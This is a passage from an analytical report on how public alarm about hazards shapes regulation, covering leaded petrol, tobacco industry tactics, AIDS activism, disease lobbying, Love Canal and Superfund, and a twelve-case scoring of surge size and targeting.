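The first effective pressure on leaded petrol came from an effort to control other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in three kinds of car emission. GM favoured the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had helped to create leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol for its new cars. It had sold its share of Ethyl by then, and its interests had changed much as DuPont's did over CFCs.

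Catalytic converters would eventually have ended most use of lead in gasoline as drivers scrapped their old cars, but the EPA wanted a faster reduction on health grounds. Two of its newest employees, Bridbord and Hanson, drafted the rule. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they write that their superiors gave them the job because nobody else was available, and that few colleagues expected them to succeed. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job.

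The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order requiring a decision. Ethyl sued and won in January 1975, but in March 1976 the full appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the EPA could act against a danger without first proving actual harm. The decision greatly reduced the government's burden of proof, though it stopped short of making companies prove safety, which Henderson had wanted.

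By 1984 the remaining problem was largely one of price. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so drivers put it into about 15.5 per cent of the cars that needed unleaded, which damaged their converters. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, calculated for the EPA what would happen if the limit fell from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1. Their estimates for 1986 were:

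| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less heart disease and stroke in middle-aged men | 5,897 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Children's medical care and special education | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |

The evidence on heart disease was new, and the EPA chose not to rely on it. Even without it, the benefits came to $1,923 million, more than three times the cost. Maintenance savings alone would have covered the cost, so the industry could not easily claim that drivers would lose. The new limit took full effect in January 1986, and Congress banned the remaining leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. EPA (2018) cites this case as evidence against the common fear that economic analysis always weakens environmental rules.

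The median blood lead level in American children aged one to five fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 0.7 in 2015–2016, according to EPA (2019). Some of the decline came from removing lead from paint, food cans and water pipes. But average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol, and researchers found similar patterns on other continents.

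Leaded petrol ended for several reasons. Catalytic converters divided the car industry from the lead industry, and the health rule helped to end leaded petrol sooner than if regulators had waited for old cars to wear out. Patterson's work mattered less directly than many accounts suggest. Bridbord and Hanson thought he was probably right, but they left his studies out of the legal case because they could not link the findings to particular amounts of lead in petrol and expected the industry to attack them. Needleman's results on IQ came too late for the 1973 rule but strengthened the case for the 1985 one.

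### Four methods of resistance

Lead and tobacco companies both disputed the science. By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying there was no proof. A tobacco executive described the strategy in a 1969 memo, writing "Doubt is our product". Uncertainty alone may persuade a legislature to wait, so a company using this method doesn't have to show that its product is safe.

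Controlling the research is more powerful, since it can prevent damaging evidence from appearing at all. The cigarette makers founded a research committee in 1954 and spent roughly $300 million through it and its successor, much of it on questions other than whether smoking causes disease. But they never dominated the subject as Kehoe dominated lead. Governments, universities and cancer charities studied smoking independently, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it caused lung cancer in men, 14 years after the first strong studies. The government took almost 50 years after Bayway to limit lead in petrol. Other differences also contributed to this gap. For example, researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers, but everyone breathed lead.

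A company gains from delay because it can keep selling the product. Ethyl's lawsuit held up the first cuts in lead for more than a year, when American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of it annually. The lead industry tried again to undo the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011). Tobacco companies won a much longer delay. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted the agency that authority. Congress did not do so until 2009.

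The last method is to accept a law but weaken it. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require every cigarette packet and advertisement to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. The next year Congress instead required packets to state that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The law, which the industry supported, also stopped the commission for four years from requiring warnings in advertisements and prevented states from adding their own.

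A stricter law can work in an industry's favour. From 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7 per cent in three years. The companies then agreed to stop advertising on television and radio, and Congress banned such advertising from 1971. Most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared too, and consumption rose by about 4 per cent over the next three years. Other things also affected smoking in those years, but the episode suggests that how strict a law looks does not reliably show how well it will work.

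### When the industry has a point

Regulators often need companies' knowledge. Only refiners could say in detail how their plants would make up for the lead removed from petrol. The EPA's 1985 rule let refiners that cut lead early save their unused allowance for later, which lowered the cost. Criticism from opponents can also improve a rule. The EPA's first proposal on leaded petrol relied on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood. The industry attacked the equation at the hearings, and independent scientists also found it weak. Bridbord and Hanson replaced it with better evidence that children were swallowing lead in dirt and dust, which made the final rule easier to defend in court.

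Forecasts of ruin deserve more suspicion. At the same hearings, witnesses warned that removing lead would endanger as many as 50 refineries. Only one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rule. A warning that refiners would replace lead with cancer-causing chemicals was partly right. Refiners did use more of these compounds, and in 1990 Congress limited one of them, benzene, in petrol sold in the most polluted cities.

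Airbags are a clearer case. For years car makers warned that an airbag strong enough to stop an adult without a seat belt could kill a small child, but the American government designed its test around an unbelted man. Its safety agency later estimated that airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Many of them were children, and most of the deaths were in cars built before the agency allowed gentler airbags. Airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives, so the manufacturers were wrong to resist them for so long, but they were right that the force was dangerous. They had warned of a specific injury that engineers could reproduce with a child-sized dummy, and regulators can test an objection like that whatever the motives of the people who raise it.

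An industry may also police itself well. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open in much the same way at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In December 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Its inspectors grade each plant in confidence, and chief executives hear the results in front of their peers. Poor grades can raise a company's insurance premiums. In 1988, after regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty, the institute told the owner's board that the company's managers were not fixing the problem, and the top executives soon left.

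Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. The government tightened its own rules over the same period, so the institute wasn't responsible for the whole decline. The institute also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the reason the companies cooperated. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed every plant in the country, so each company had a financial interest in the others' safety. They also knew that a federal regulator could shut them down. Ethyl faced neither pressure after 1926. It made its factories safer and kept selling lead, but the public was exposed through ordinary use of the product. An industry body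 could have ended that exposure only by ending the sales that funded its own work.

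## What do organised groups of victims and activists change?

Organised groups of victims and activists can keep winning funding and laws after most people have lost interest in a hazard, because those who are ill, bereaved or living beside a waste dump have a lasting reason to press for action. Companies can also outlast public attention. Ethyl, for example, could pay lobbyists and scientists for decades after newspapers stopped covering the deaths at Bayway. However, the remedy that victims and activists want may not be the one that reduces harm most, and a group that pursues the wrong remedy does more damage the longer it lasts.

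### How AIDS patients learned the science

AIDS activism is the best-documented success. In its early years in the United States, AIDS mostly killed gay men, many of them in their twenties and thirties. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, explains why they were unusually able to organise. From 1985 a blood test could show that people carried the virus years before they fell ill, which gave them time to campaign. Gay communities already had organisations, money and practice in arguing with doctors, who had classed homosexuality as an illness until the 1970s. Their members also included many scientists, nurses and teachers.

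ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in 1987. More than 1,000 people protested at the FDA in 1988, and a similar number protested at the NIH in 1990. The protests made officials listen, but criticising the design of a drug trial required scientific knowledge, so some activists taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he joined, stayed up one night listing the scientific words he didn't know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture to researchers, but that Harrington had since become an important contributor.

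Activists had other sources of influence. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and ACT UP could claim to speak for those patients. Its members combined moral and scientific arguments. They said that admitting women, minorities and drug users to trials would be fairer and would show whether a drug worked in everyone who would take it.

Activists also joined an existing dispute among doctors about how to design clinical trials. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which admit only similar patients to keep the results clean, with "pragmatic" ones, which resemble ordinary medical practice. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection, could not enter a trial because he had already taken another drug for it, and his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took extra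 medicines. Patients therefore knew, as the designers of fastidious trials did not, that rules meant to keep the data clean were contaminating it. Researchers eventually accepted broader entry criteria and let participants take other drugs, and activists became voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw the trials.

Epstein told the story at greater length in *Impure Science* (1996). *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objected that the book sometimes treats AIDS activists as a single group. The activists were divided, and their disagreements led to some of their most useful work.

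### Access and answers

The activists' first demand was for speed. FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* describes three main reforms:

| Year | Reform | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Treatment use | Very ill patients could take a drug in the late stages of testing |
| 1992 | Parallel track | Patients who could not join a trial could get the drug while the trial continued |
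| 1992 | Accelerated approval | A company could sell a drug on early evidence if it later proved the benefit |

Drug companies and some officials had their own reasons for wanting lighter regulation, so the activists had powerful allies. More than 21,000 people received one drug, ddI, before the FDA approved it in 1991.

Accelerated approval relies on a surrogate, a laboratory measurement that probably predicts whether patients will live longer. For AIDS it was usually the number of CD4 cells, the T cells that HIV destroys. Surrogates can be misleading, and Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, gave the example of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known danger sign after a heart attack. A trial linked the drugs to a 250 per cent increase in deaths.

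A meeting with activists prompted the warning from David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner. A few years earlier, activists had climbed the walls of his agency's building to demand new drugs. Now a group of them was asking him not to approve HIV drugs too quickly.

Harrington's *Access Versus Answers* (1996) explains the reversal. In 1992 the FDA approved the drug ddC for use with AZT, the first AIDS drug, on very thin evidence. The manufacturer, Roche, promised follow-up studies and, by Harrington's account, never carried them out. A 1993 trial did not show that the combination worked better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. Harrington and his allies concluded that thousands of people were taking expensive, toxic drugs without knowing whether they helped.

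In June 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, joined three other organisations in asking Kessler to delay approving saquinavir, Roche's next drug. According to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, no AIDS activist had ever said "not so fast" about a drug's approval. Many other activists were furious. Harrington reports that Roche then doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 to 3,000 patients. Another company, Abbott, tested its drug ritonavir using a design the activists had proposed. Patients could take whichever existing drugs they liked, and the trial randomly assigned them to add either ritonavir or a placebo. In early 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months among people with advanced AIDS.

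Harrington was describing his own campaign, so he may exaggerate its effect on the companies. But Kessler independently confirms the pressure, and Epstein had noticed the same change of mind among activists on the East Coast. American deaths from AIDS fell by more than 60 per cent between 1995 and 1998, as doctors combined the new drugs with older ones. Activists can't claim most of the credit, because company chemists had designed the drugs using years of publicly funded research on the virus. The activists helped doctors find out sooner which drugs prolonged life.

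### Did other diseases lose out?

Johnson and Coleman (2005), in *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs*, give the federal health department's AIDS spending. These figures leave out Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programmes, whose costs rise automatically with the number of patients:

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 0.2 |
| 1985 | 109 |
| 1988 | 962 |
| 1992 | 1,963 |
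| 2002 | 5,789 |
| 2005 | 6,267 |

This surge began before ACT UP existed, with the budget more than doubling in fiscal 1986. The actor Rock Hudson's death from AIDS in October 1985 had put the disease on front pages, and older gay organisations had been lobbying since the early 1980s. Organised pressure probably mattered more later. Spending nearly tripled between 1992 and 2002, although effective treatment had made the epidemic much less frightening to the general public. But part of that growth came from the treatment's success, since surviving patients needed drugs for life. Research and prevention fell from 51 per cent of the department's total AIDS spending, including insurance, in 1992 to about 27 per cent in 2005.

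Scientists and politicians complained that AIDS was taking money from other diseases. The National Academies' *Supporting the NIH AIDS Research Program*, a 1991 review, found that this was true in the first few years, when NIH had to divert money from other research. Congress then began to add funds, and by 1990 AIDS received 9.8 per cent of the NIH budget. After adjusting for inflation in research costs, NIH's total budget was 28.8 per cent larger than in 1981. Without the AIDS money, the rise was about 16 per cent, though 1981 was a lean year to start from. Funding for other diseases therefore grew during the AIDS surge. It would have grown more if Congress had given them the AIDS money instead, but nobody can say whether Congress would have done so.

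How spending compares with harm also depends on the date. In 1987 Americans lost 432,000 years of life before the age of 65 to AIDS, about a quarter of the loss from cancer, yet research spending on AIDS was approaching the level for cancer. The reviewers expected the loss to reach at least 1.2 million years by 1991. Spending on a growing epidemic should be higher than the deaths so far would justify on their own.

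### Disease lobbies

Other patients learned how to organise from the AIDS campaign. Breast cancer groups formed a national coalition in 1991 and, Epstein reports, openly acknowledged that they had learned from AIDS activists. By the late 1990s members of Congress were asking whether NIH favoured the diseases with the best lobbyists. NIH answered that it followed scientific opportunity, according to *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting* (Johnson 1998).

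In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 diseases with six measures of the harm each disease did. Spending had no relation to the number of new cases, the number of people living with the disease or the days they spent in hospital. It was weakly related to deaths and years of life lost, and fairly strongly related to disability-adjusted life years (a correlation of 0.62). AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more money than predicted, whichever measure was used for the prediction, while chronic lung disease and stomach ulcers received less.

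Later studies found the same diseases favoured. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum and colleagues, 2011) reported that funding matched burden no better than it had a decade earlier. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021) covers 46 diseases and found that the best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008. After controlling for past funding, burden added nothing significant. This may understate the role of burden a little, because past funding may already reflect it. But changes in burden didn't track funding either, so a disease that has won funding tends to keep it whether or not the case for it still holds.

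Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found an even weaker match between burden and funding. In their sample of 27 diseases, each measure of burden explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in funding. The gap between this result and the 1999 correlation suggests that much depends on which diseases researchers include and how they scale the figures. Carter and Gevorkian attribute a recent decline in the match to increased spending on Alzheimer's disease, which also has a strong lobby.

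The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best (2012) studied lobbying for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Each $1,000 that a disease's advocates spent on lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money the next year, according to The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013). This doesn't prove that lobbying increased the funding, because advocates may spend most when Congress is already becoming more sympathetic to their cause, and Best could not separate the two effects.

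Her more original finding is that advocates changed the criteria for funding. According to a summary on the sociology website The Society Pages, they taught policymakers to see patients, rather than scientists, as the beneficiaries of research money. Politicians then began to compare diseases by dollars per death, usually using AIDS as the benchmark. This should have helped underfunded diseases that kill many people, but once patients were seen as the beneficiaries, legislators also began to consider whether they deserved help. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding* reports that lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, received smaller yearly funding increases than their death tolls and advocacy predicted. Lung cancer also kills most patients quickly, which leaves fewer survivors to campaign.

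Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*, studied how lobbying influenced NIH funding for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Groups that lobbied were more likely to get "soft earmarks", passages in which congressional committees urge NIH to pay attention to a disease without ordering it to. NIH responded mainly through special invitations for research on a chosen topic, which account for less than a third of its grants. Ordinary grants, which scientists propose and other scientists judge, showed no such link. Lobbying affected only a small part of the agency's funding.

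Lobbying was also heavier for diseases that did more harm, and it was more likely to go with a change in funding where the science looked promising. Hegde and Sampat suggest that lobbyists may give officials useful information. I find this more convincing than the idea that lobbying simply buys funding, at least for rare diseases, which officials may know nothing about. It is less convincing for large, well-known diseases, where ignorance is a poor explanation for decades of uneven funding. And when the total budget shrinks, as Hughes pointed out in Nature Medicine in 2013, more money for one disease means less for others.

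### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried about 21,000 tons of toxic waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the school board for $1. The board built a school there, and developers built houses nearby.

In 1978, after chemicals had seeped into basements in the Love Canal neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, a resident named Lois Gibbs went door to door collecting reports of illness. Her son attended the local school and had developed epilepsy. The state closed the school that August and moved out the 239 families living nearest the waste. In May 1980 the EPA announced that 11 of 36 residents in a small study had damaged chromosomes. The study lacked a proper comparison group, and outside scientists soon rejected it. Angry residents held two EPA officials in a house for several hours, and two days later President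 Carter declared an emergency that let more than 700 other families leave. In December Congress created Superfund, which taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up abandoned waste sites and made polluters pay where the government could find them.

In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein used Love Canal as a leading example of an "availability cascade". People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. When a few people say that a site is causing illness, others who know nothing about it take their concern as evidence, and each new believer makes the claim look better supported. Those who doubt it may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. News coverage adds more examples, so the belief reinforces itself. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and Gibbs was very good at starting one.

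The theory describes how a belief spreads, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that true beliefs can spread the same way. Deciding whether Love Canal was a false alarm therefore takes separate evidence of harm. State researchers later followed about 6,000 former residents and found no overall excess of cancer. They did find some signs of reproductive harm, including more premature births than expected, but these findings were based on small numbers.

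### What the clean-ups bought

The argument that Superfund wasted money relies largely on work by James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi in the 1990s. They took the EPA's risk assessments for 150 sites, replaced worst-case assumptions with average ones, and counted the people who lived nearby. At most of the sites, cleaning up would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented. The most effective 5 per cent of the spending would prevent over 99 per cent of the cancers. They also found that the EPA chose stricter clean-ups where more residents voted, which suggests that local voters influenced how the money was spent.

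Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher used house prices to look for benefits of any kind from Superfund clean-ups, because people who value a clean-up should pay more to live near it. In 1982 the EPA scored 690 sites for danger and put the 400 with the highest scores on its first Superfund list. Sites just above and just below the cut-off were much alike, so differences in later house prices nearby should show the effect of Superfund. They reported in 2008 that prices near the listed sites had grown hardly any faster over two decades than near the unlisted ones. They concluded that local benefits were well below the average cost of $43 million a site.

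House prices can only reflect dangers that buyers know about. Greenstone and Gallagher also used average prices for whole census tracts, which may hide gains close to the site. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Christopher Timmins used finer data and found that completed clean-ups raised nearby prices by about 15 per cent.

Greenstone helped produce the strongest evidence on the other side. In 2011 he, Janet Currie and Enrico Moretti compared births to mothers within two kilometres of a site with those to mothers two to five kilometres away, before and after the clean-up. Before the clean-up, living close to a site was associated with a 20 to 25 per cent higher risk of birth defects. Claudia Persico and colleagues later compared siblings in Florida and found that children whose mothers lived near a site before its clean-up were 7.4 percentage points more likely to repeat a school year than siblings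 conceived afterwards. Heather Klemick and colleagues found that clean-ups of lead-contaminated sites cut the risk of high blood lead in nearby children by 13 to 26 per cent.

These results could greatly change the balance of costs and benefits. Suppose mothers near a site have 200 babies a year, 3 per cent of them have a birth defect, and a clean-up cuts this by a fifth. The clean-up would prevent 36 cases in 30 years, at about $1.2 million each if it costs $43 million. It would prevent almost no cases at a site with few neighbours.

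So the usual view that Superfund wasted money still holds for many individual sites, but not for the programme as a whole. Hamilton and Viscusi were probably right about cancer, but it was a mistake to count only cancer. The new evidence doesn't justify strict clean-ups where hardly anyone lives, and it can't show that the money did more good than it would have done elsewhere. Some of the money did nothing for anyone's health. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found in 1992 that insurers were spending 88 per cent of their Superfund money on lawyers and similar costs. Gibbs's neighbours had been right to worry about their children, although the evidence they had at the time did not justify it.

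### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in California in 1980, after a man with previous drink-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. Experiments on named victims give little reason to expect one child's story to change policy by itself. Lightner's group built a lasting organisation around such stories and asked for measures already supported by evidence. Many states had lowered the drinking age in the early 1970s and then seen more young people die in crashes, so it was reasonable to expect that raising it would reduce deaths. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold road money from states that did not raise the age to 21. The group spent much of the next two decades pressing for a lower limit on alcohol in drivers' blood, and in 2000 Congress used the same threat to make states adopt one.

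In the United States, deaths in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 10,000 in 2011. Safer cars and changing habits account for part of the fall. Some economists doubt that raising the drinking age to 21, which Mothers Against Drunk Driving campaigned for, did much in states that raised it only under federal pressure. The group has had less success with its own idea of panels at which bereaved relatives speak to convicted drivers. Most careful studies have found that the panels do little to stop these drivers reoffending.

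### When a group steers well

Victims of a hazard have a reason to persist, but they can still be wrong about the remedy. AIDS activists could find out when they were wrong because they took the drugs themselves, saw friends die while taking them, and could see a trial's results within a year or two. Campaigners against drunk driving could check the number of road deaths every year. A family near a waste dump can't observe a small change in cancer risk, so it can't tell from experience when further digging has stopped helping, and other people pay for the digging. Groups campaigning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, as some do about AI, have even less evidence to show them when they are wrong.

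Feedback is of little use to patient groups that can't interpret it. Gregg Gonsalves, one of the activists who turned against hasty approvals, argues in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that later groups copied the demand for access but forgot about evidence. His example is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Only one of its two main trials suggested a benefit, and that benefit was small. The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for it anyway. In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug removed a protein from the brain, although the agency's own outside experts had advised against it. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Alzheimer's patients decline slowly and unevenly, so neither they nor their families could have told from experience whether it was working.

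Learning the technical detail can also divide a movement. Epstein found that the activists who mastered it grew closer to the researchers and further from other members, some of whom accused them of losing touch with the people they represented. In 1994 these activists were a minority, and if ACT UP's wider membership had voted, saquinavir would probably have gone on sale with a smaller trial.

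## Which features set the size of a surge, and which set its target?

AIDS activists and the residents of Love Canal both won large, lasting programmes, but the money spent on AIDS did more to reduce the harm. Knowledge of the cause might explain the difference. Researchers had identified the virus behind AIDS by 1984, while in 1980 nobody could show what the chemicals buried at Love Canal had done to the people living nearby. Fear and organisation don't explain the difference, because both hazards were frightening and both campaigns were well organised.

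The contrast suggests that dread, visible victims and constituencies may mostly make a surge larger, while an available fix, agreement on the cause and weak industry opposition may mostly make it well targeted.

### Scoring twelve cases

A feature scores high if it was clearly present when attention to the hazard peaked, low if it was absent or nearly so, and mixed if it was partial or disputed. The fix scores high only if people already knew it would work and could afford it.

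A surge is large if it brought more than $1 billion a year in today's money, or a binding law that forced a whole industry to change its practices. It is medium if it brought a binding but weak law, and small otherwise. Targeting is good if most of the effort acted on a known cause of the harm. It is mixed if much of the effort was wasted or its value is uncertain. It is poor if most of the effort did not act on a known cause, or if the remedy probably did more harm than it prevented.

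| Case | Dread | Victims | Constituency | Agreement on cause | Fix | Opposition | Size | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1924–26 | High | High | Low | Low | Mixed | High | Small | Poor |
| Sulfanilamide elixir, 1937–38 | Mixed | High | High | High | High | Mixed | Large | Good |
| Cancer, 1971 | High | High | High | Low | Low | Low | Large | Mixed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mixed | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Small | Mixed |
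| Love Canal, 1978–80 | High | Mixed | High | Low | Mixed | Mixed | Large | Mixed |
| AIDS, 1985–96 | High | High | High | High | Mixed | Low | Large | Good |
| CFCs, 1985–90 | Mixed | Low | Mixed | Mixed | High | Mixed | Large | Good |
| Climate change (Kyoto), 1997 | Low | Low | Mixed | Mixed | Low | High | Medium | Mixed |
| Year 2000 fault | Mixed | Low | Low | High | High | Low | Large | Mixed |
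| Large asteroids, from 1994 | Low | Low | Mixed | High | High | Low | Small | Good |
| Terrorism after September 2001 | High | High | Mixed | High | Mixed | Low | Large | Poor |
| German reactors, 2011 | High | Mixed | High | Mixed | Mixed | High | Large | Poor |

CFCs show how the rule works. Attention peaked between the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 and the treaty of 1987. People feared skin cancer but not sudden mass death, so dread is mixed. Nobody could name a person whom CFCs had killed, so victims score low. Chemists accepted that chlorine could destroy ozone but had not proved that it caused the hole, so agreement is mixed. American producers had come to accept a treaty but European producers had not, so opposition is mixed. A network of scientists and officials kept pressing for limits without a mass movement behind it, so constituency is mixed.

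The fix is the hardest to score. It scores high because spray can makers had already switched and most other customers could afford a substitute. A stricter score would be mixed, because the main substitute for refrigerators was not yet on sale. The outcome is easier to score because governments soon agreed to end production of the gases that were destroying the ozone.

### Testing the hypothesis

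Suppose each high score counts as 2, each mixed score as 1 and each low score as 0, with the count reversed for opposition so that weak opposition earns 2. Each group of three features then gives every case a total out of 6:

| Features added together | Total | Cases | Large surge | Good targeting | Poor targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread, victims, constituency | 5–6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Dread, victims, constituency | 0–4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
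| Agreement, fix, weak opposition | 4–6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Agreement, fix, weak opposition | 0–2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The evidence fits the hypothesis fairly well. High totals for dread, victims and constituency always coincided with large surges but made almost no difference to targeting. All four well-targeted surges had high totals for agreement, fix and weak opposition, and those totals were only weakly related to the size of a surge.

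Among single features, a ready fix and agreement on the cause predicted good targeting equally well. Each scored high in five cases, and three of those five were well targeted, compared with one of the other seven. Industry opposition mattered mainly when it was strong. None of the three surges that met strong opposition was well targeted, but only two of the six that met little opposition were.

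### Cases that break the pattern

Leaded petrol caused frightening symptoms, and workers' deaths made the front pages, but little action followed. The Ethyl Corporation kept lobbying after the newspapers lost interest, and no organised group opposed it. Fear and deaths seem to produce a large response only if someone keeps pressing for action or the government acts before attention fades.

The year 2000 fault and CFCs produced large surges without visible victims. In both cases, self-interest took the place of a constituency. Computer owners paid for repairs because their businesses were at risk, and DuPont expected to profit from a treaty.

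The size of a surge also depends on how much the remedy costs, so a small surge is not a failure if the remedy is cheap. Organisations spent heavily on the date fault because they had so many programs to repair, whereas NASA could look for large asteroids very cheaply.

The response to September 11 is the clearest exception to the pattern in targeting. Everyone soon knew who had carried out the attacks, and no industry resisted new security measures, but most of the money went to measures unlikely to justify their cost. The lack of opposition may have made waste easier. Security contractors gained from the spending, as computer consultants had from Y2K work, and few people with money at stake had a reason to ask whether each measure worked. Oil refiners had such a reason in the case of the EPA's rule on leaded petrol, and their criticism improved the rule.

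AIDS is a more encouraging exception. No treatment worked well for long until 1996, but the effort was well targeted because researchers knew the cause and could test drugs against it.

### Dread without a ready fix

In all six cases of high dread, nobody had a ready fix, and the response depended on what specialists and officials could do instead. Money could speed up AIDS research because scientists had a virus to study. For most cancers they had no such starting point, but a confident plan attracted money anyway. After September 11, officials turned to visible precautions such as airport screening. Germany closed nuclear reactors, which people feared more than coal, and burned more coal.

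The misdirected effort in these cases could be due to the lack of a ready fix rather than to dread. The twelve cases can't separate the two explanations because none combines high dread with a ready fix. Polio is an example of that combination. American parents dreaded it, and a charity that had raised money for years helped pay for a vaccine, which went on sale in 1955. Reported cases fell from about 29,000 that year to under 1,000 in 1962. COVID-19 was also frightening, and the money spent on vaccines went to a remedy that was nearly ready. Both examples suggest that dread does little damage when people know what to do.

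Dreaded hazards often lack a fix, and the two traits may be linked. Psychologists count lack of control as part of dread, so a hazard with a cheap remedy will usually score lower on it. People may also deal with such hazards before they become frightening.

The effect of strong industry opposition depended on who was campaigning against the industry. German utilities won extensions to the operating lives of their reactors in 2010, but an anti-nuclear movement with decades of experience helped reverse that decision within months of Fukushima. Ethyl faced no comparable movement in 1925. The German movement's organisation increased the size of the public response but did not direct it towards saving lives.

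### Other comparisons of crises

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, uses ten case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan to compare responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments made cosmetic changes that hid inaction, and others tightened standards, required more disclosure or reorganised their agencies.

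Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) mainly wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis rather than whether it does. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of the book they edited, they explain that they studied cases in which some change had typically followed, so the book can't show how often a crisis leads to reform. They suggest that mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have brought little regulatory change in the United States, while the acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis.

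It does offer an explanation of why some reforms are substantial. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a talk about the project, listed five influences:

- how much work the government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear victims and villains
- whether people thought the crisis had implications for them, because it happened nearby or involved similar technology or institutions
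- how effectively someone turned the crisis into a story that changed the politics
- whether similar crises kept happening, which adds pressure and gives officials time to improve their ideas

Blocked reforms are close to what this report means by an available fix, such as the bill that was waiting when the elixir killed its victims. Villains, repetition and a sense of closeness add to the six features. Closeness could help explain why Fukushima affected Germany so strongly. Like Japan, Germany was a rich democracy with modern reactors, although it did not face the same danger from tsunamis.

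However, Balleisen was asking what makes a change significant rather than cosmetic, and a significant change, such as closing German reactors, can still be aimed at the wrong thing. His list bears more on the size of a surge than on its target. The six features are no better at predicting the form of a response. In *Recalibrating Risk*, a talk at the same conference, Wiener (2014) listed eight forms, from replacing officials to paying for new technology. A hazard that scores high for dread could lead to any of them.

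*Policy Shock* proposes creating permanent expert agencies to investigate crises. Balleisen's models included the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The proposal bears on targeting because such an agency can help people agree on the cause while they are still paying attention. It would help much less with a hazard like the chemicals at Love Canal, whose health effects took decades of research to estimate.

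Votes in Congress give less support to the idea that disasters produce reform. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, compared House of Representatives members' votes on 15 measures linked to five disasters with their votes on other environmental measures. The disasters were Love Canal, Three Mile Island, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side on the measures linked to disasters. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards the environmental side on those measures.

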